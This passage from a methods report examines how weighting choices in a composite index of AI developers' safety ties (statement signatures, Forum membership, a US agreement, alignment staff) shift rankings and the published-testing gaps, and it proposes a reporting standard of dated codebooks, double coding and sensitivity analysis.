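| Mistral, DeepSeek, Zhipu | 8 | 8 | 3 to 8 |

If weights can be zero, seven of the ten developers can come first or joint first, depending on the weights chosen. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) found something similar in the OECD's Better Life Index, which lets visitors to its website weight eleven aspects of life. Of the 36 countries, 19 could come top under some set of weights. Many countries reached their best rank with zero weight on most aspects, which defeats the purpose of having several. A small minimum weight for each tie prevents this, and here it narrows xAI's range of possible ranks from seven places to three.

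Seth and McGillivray propose a compromise in which people agree on a minimum and maximum weight for each indicator. If everyone accepted 40 to 60 percent for a signature and 10 to 30 percent for membership, xAI would always rank above Meta. If the two ranges overlapped, they would not determine which company ranks higher.

It is also possible to measure how much doubt about the weights a ranking can survive. Foster and colleagues divide the lead under the chosen weights, A, by the sum of that lead and the largest lead the other side could have under any weights, B:

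r = A / (A + B)

With weights of 40, 30 and 30 percent, xAI leads Meta by 0.1. With all the weight on Forum membership, Meta would lead by 1. So r is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent, which means that mixing in more than 9 percent of another weighting could reverse the order. Google's lead over Meta has an r of 100 percent, so no other weighting would reverse it.

### The gaps after removing the overlap

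An index should not contain the thing it is meant to explain. The OECD handbook gives the example of sustainability indices that include national income. Researchers should remove national income from such an index before comparing the two. For AI developers, the index must leave out the US agreement for the same reason. Forum membership overlaps less with the outcome, so the table shows results with and without membership. The outcome is again whether a developer had published test results by the end of 2024, and the gaps are in percentage points.

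| Indicators | Rule | Tied and published | Weakly tied and published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, Forum, US agreement | Any one | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 57 |
| Statement, Forum, US agreement | At least two | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 |
| Statement, Forum, US agreement | All three | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | 75 |
| Statement, Forum | Either | 4 of 7 (57%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 57 |
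| Statement, Forum | Both | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 |
| Statement | One indicator | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 40 |
| Statement, staff (7 companies) | Either | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | 42 |
| Statement, staff (7 companies) | Both | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 75 |

Dropping the US agreement removes a 75-point gap from the results but leaves the 57 and 58 unchanged, because the two companies that had signed an agreement already had both other ties. Dropping the Forum as well lowers the gap to 40 points. It also puts xAI above Meta, since xAI had a signatory and Meta did not. Only one indicator then remains, so no weights are needed.

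The any-tie rule separates the seven American developers from the three foreign ones, so its 57-point gap could just as well reflect nationality. Among the American companies, requiring both a signatory and Forum membership gives a 42-point gap (three of four against one of three).

### One indicator or several

According to the OECD handbook, a composite is easier to read than a long list of indicators and can cover a concept that no single indicator captures. A signature, for example, measures only endorsement, so a researcher who relies on it alone narrows the meaning of "tie" to exclude money, staff and advice.

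Combining two indicators barely protects the result from coding errors. With signatures alone, there are ten codes, and an error in any of them would move a company into the other group. Requiring both a signatory and Forum membership doubles the coding work to 20 codes, and an error in any of 11 of them would still move a company into the other group.

For now, the better main measure seems to be whether a current executive or co-founder signed the 2023 statement. Readers can check it against a public list, it needs no weights, and it shows changes that a count can hide, as happened when xAI's count stayed the same. The researcher should then describe the groups as companies with and without a signatory, rather than as "strongly tied" and "weakly tied" in general.

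That preference would change if someone produced reliable staff shares for all ten developers. Combining signatures with staff shares would cover endorsement and personnel, and neither measure requires a company to have tested anything. The coder would also need hiring dates.

### A standard for reporting

A published comparison should start with a dated codebook, written before the coding begins. The codebook should state which safety organizations count, how long former staff must have stayed, what rank a signatory must hold and how to code people who change jobs. The comparison should also include dated copies of the web pages used in the coding.

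Two people should then code every tie independently, without seeing which companies have published tests. The report should give their agreement before they discussed their differences, both as a percentage and as kappa. It should also list the cells they disagreed on, because with ten companies that list is more informative than either number.

The table should mark uncertain cells, and the report should show how the result changes with each value they could take. For example, the staff codes for xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu are uncertain at the end of 2024. If a developer needs both a signatory and former alignment staff to count as tied, only xAI's code affects the result, and the gap across all ten developers is either 58 or 86 points. If either tie is enough, only DeepSeek's and Zhipu's codes affect the result, and the gap ranges from 10 to 40 points. These figures optimistically assume that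 the other staff codes are correct.

The report should also give the gap under every index that a reasonable critic might prefer, and name the companies that change groups. Reporting the correlation between rankings is not enough. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared governments are for the possibility of sentient AI, tested an extreme change of weights. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.957 with the old one, yet ten jurisdictions moved to a different tier. A comparison of tied and weakly tied developers depends on which group each company falls into, so similar moves could overturn the result even if the rankings were highly correlated.

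Finally, the researcher should choose the main index before seeing the outcome, and publish the choice with a date. The OECD handbook notes that suitable weights can maximize or minimize an index's correlation with another variable, and the gaps in the table above range from 40 to 75 points even without unusual weights. A researcher who has read the table can't choose blindly for 2024. For December 2026, a researcher could still choose the index before recording which developers have published tests, but the choice would be only partly blind because Meta's and Amazon's recent reports are well known.
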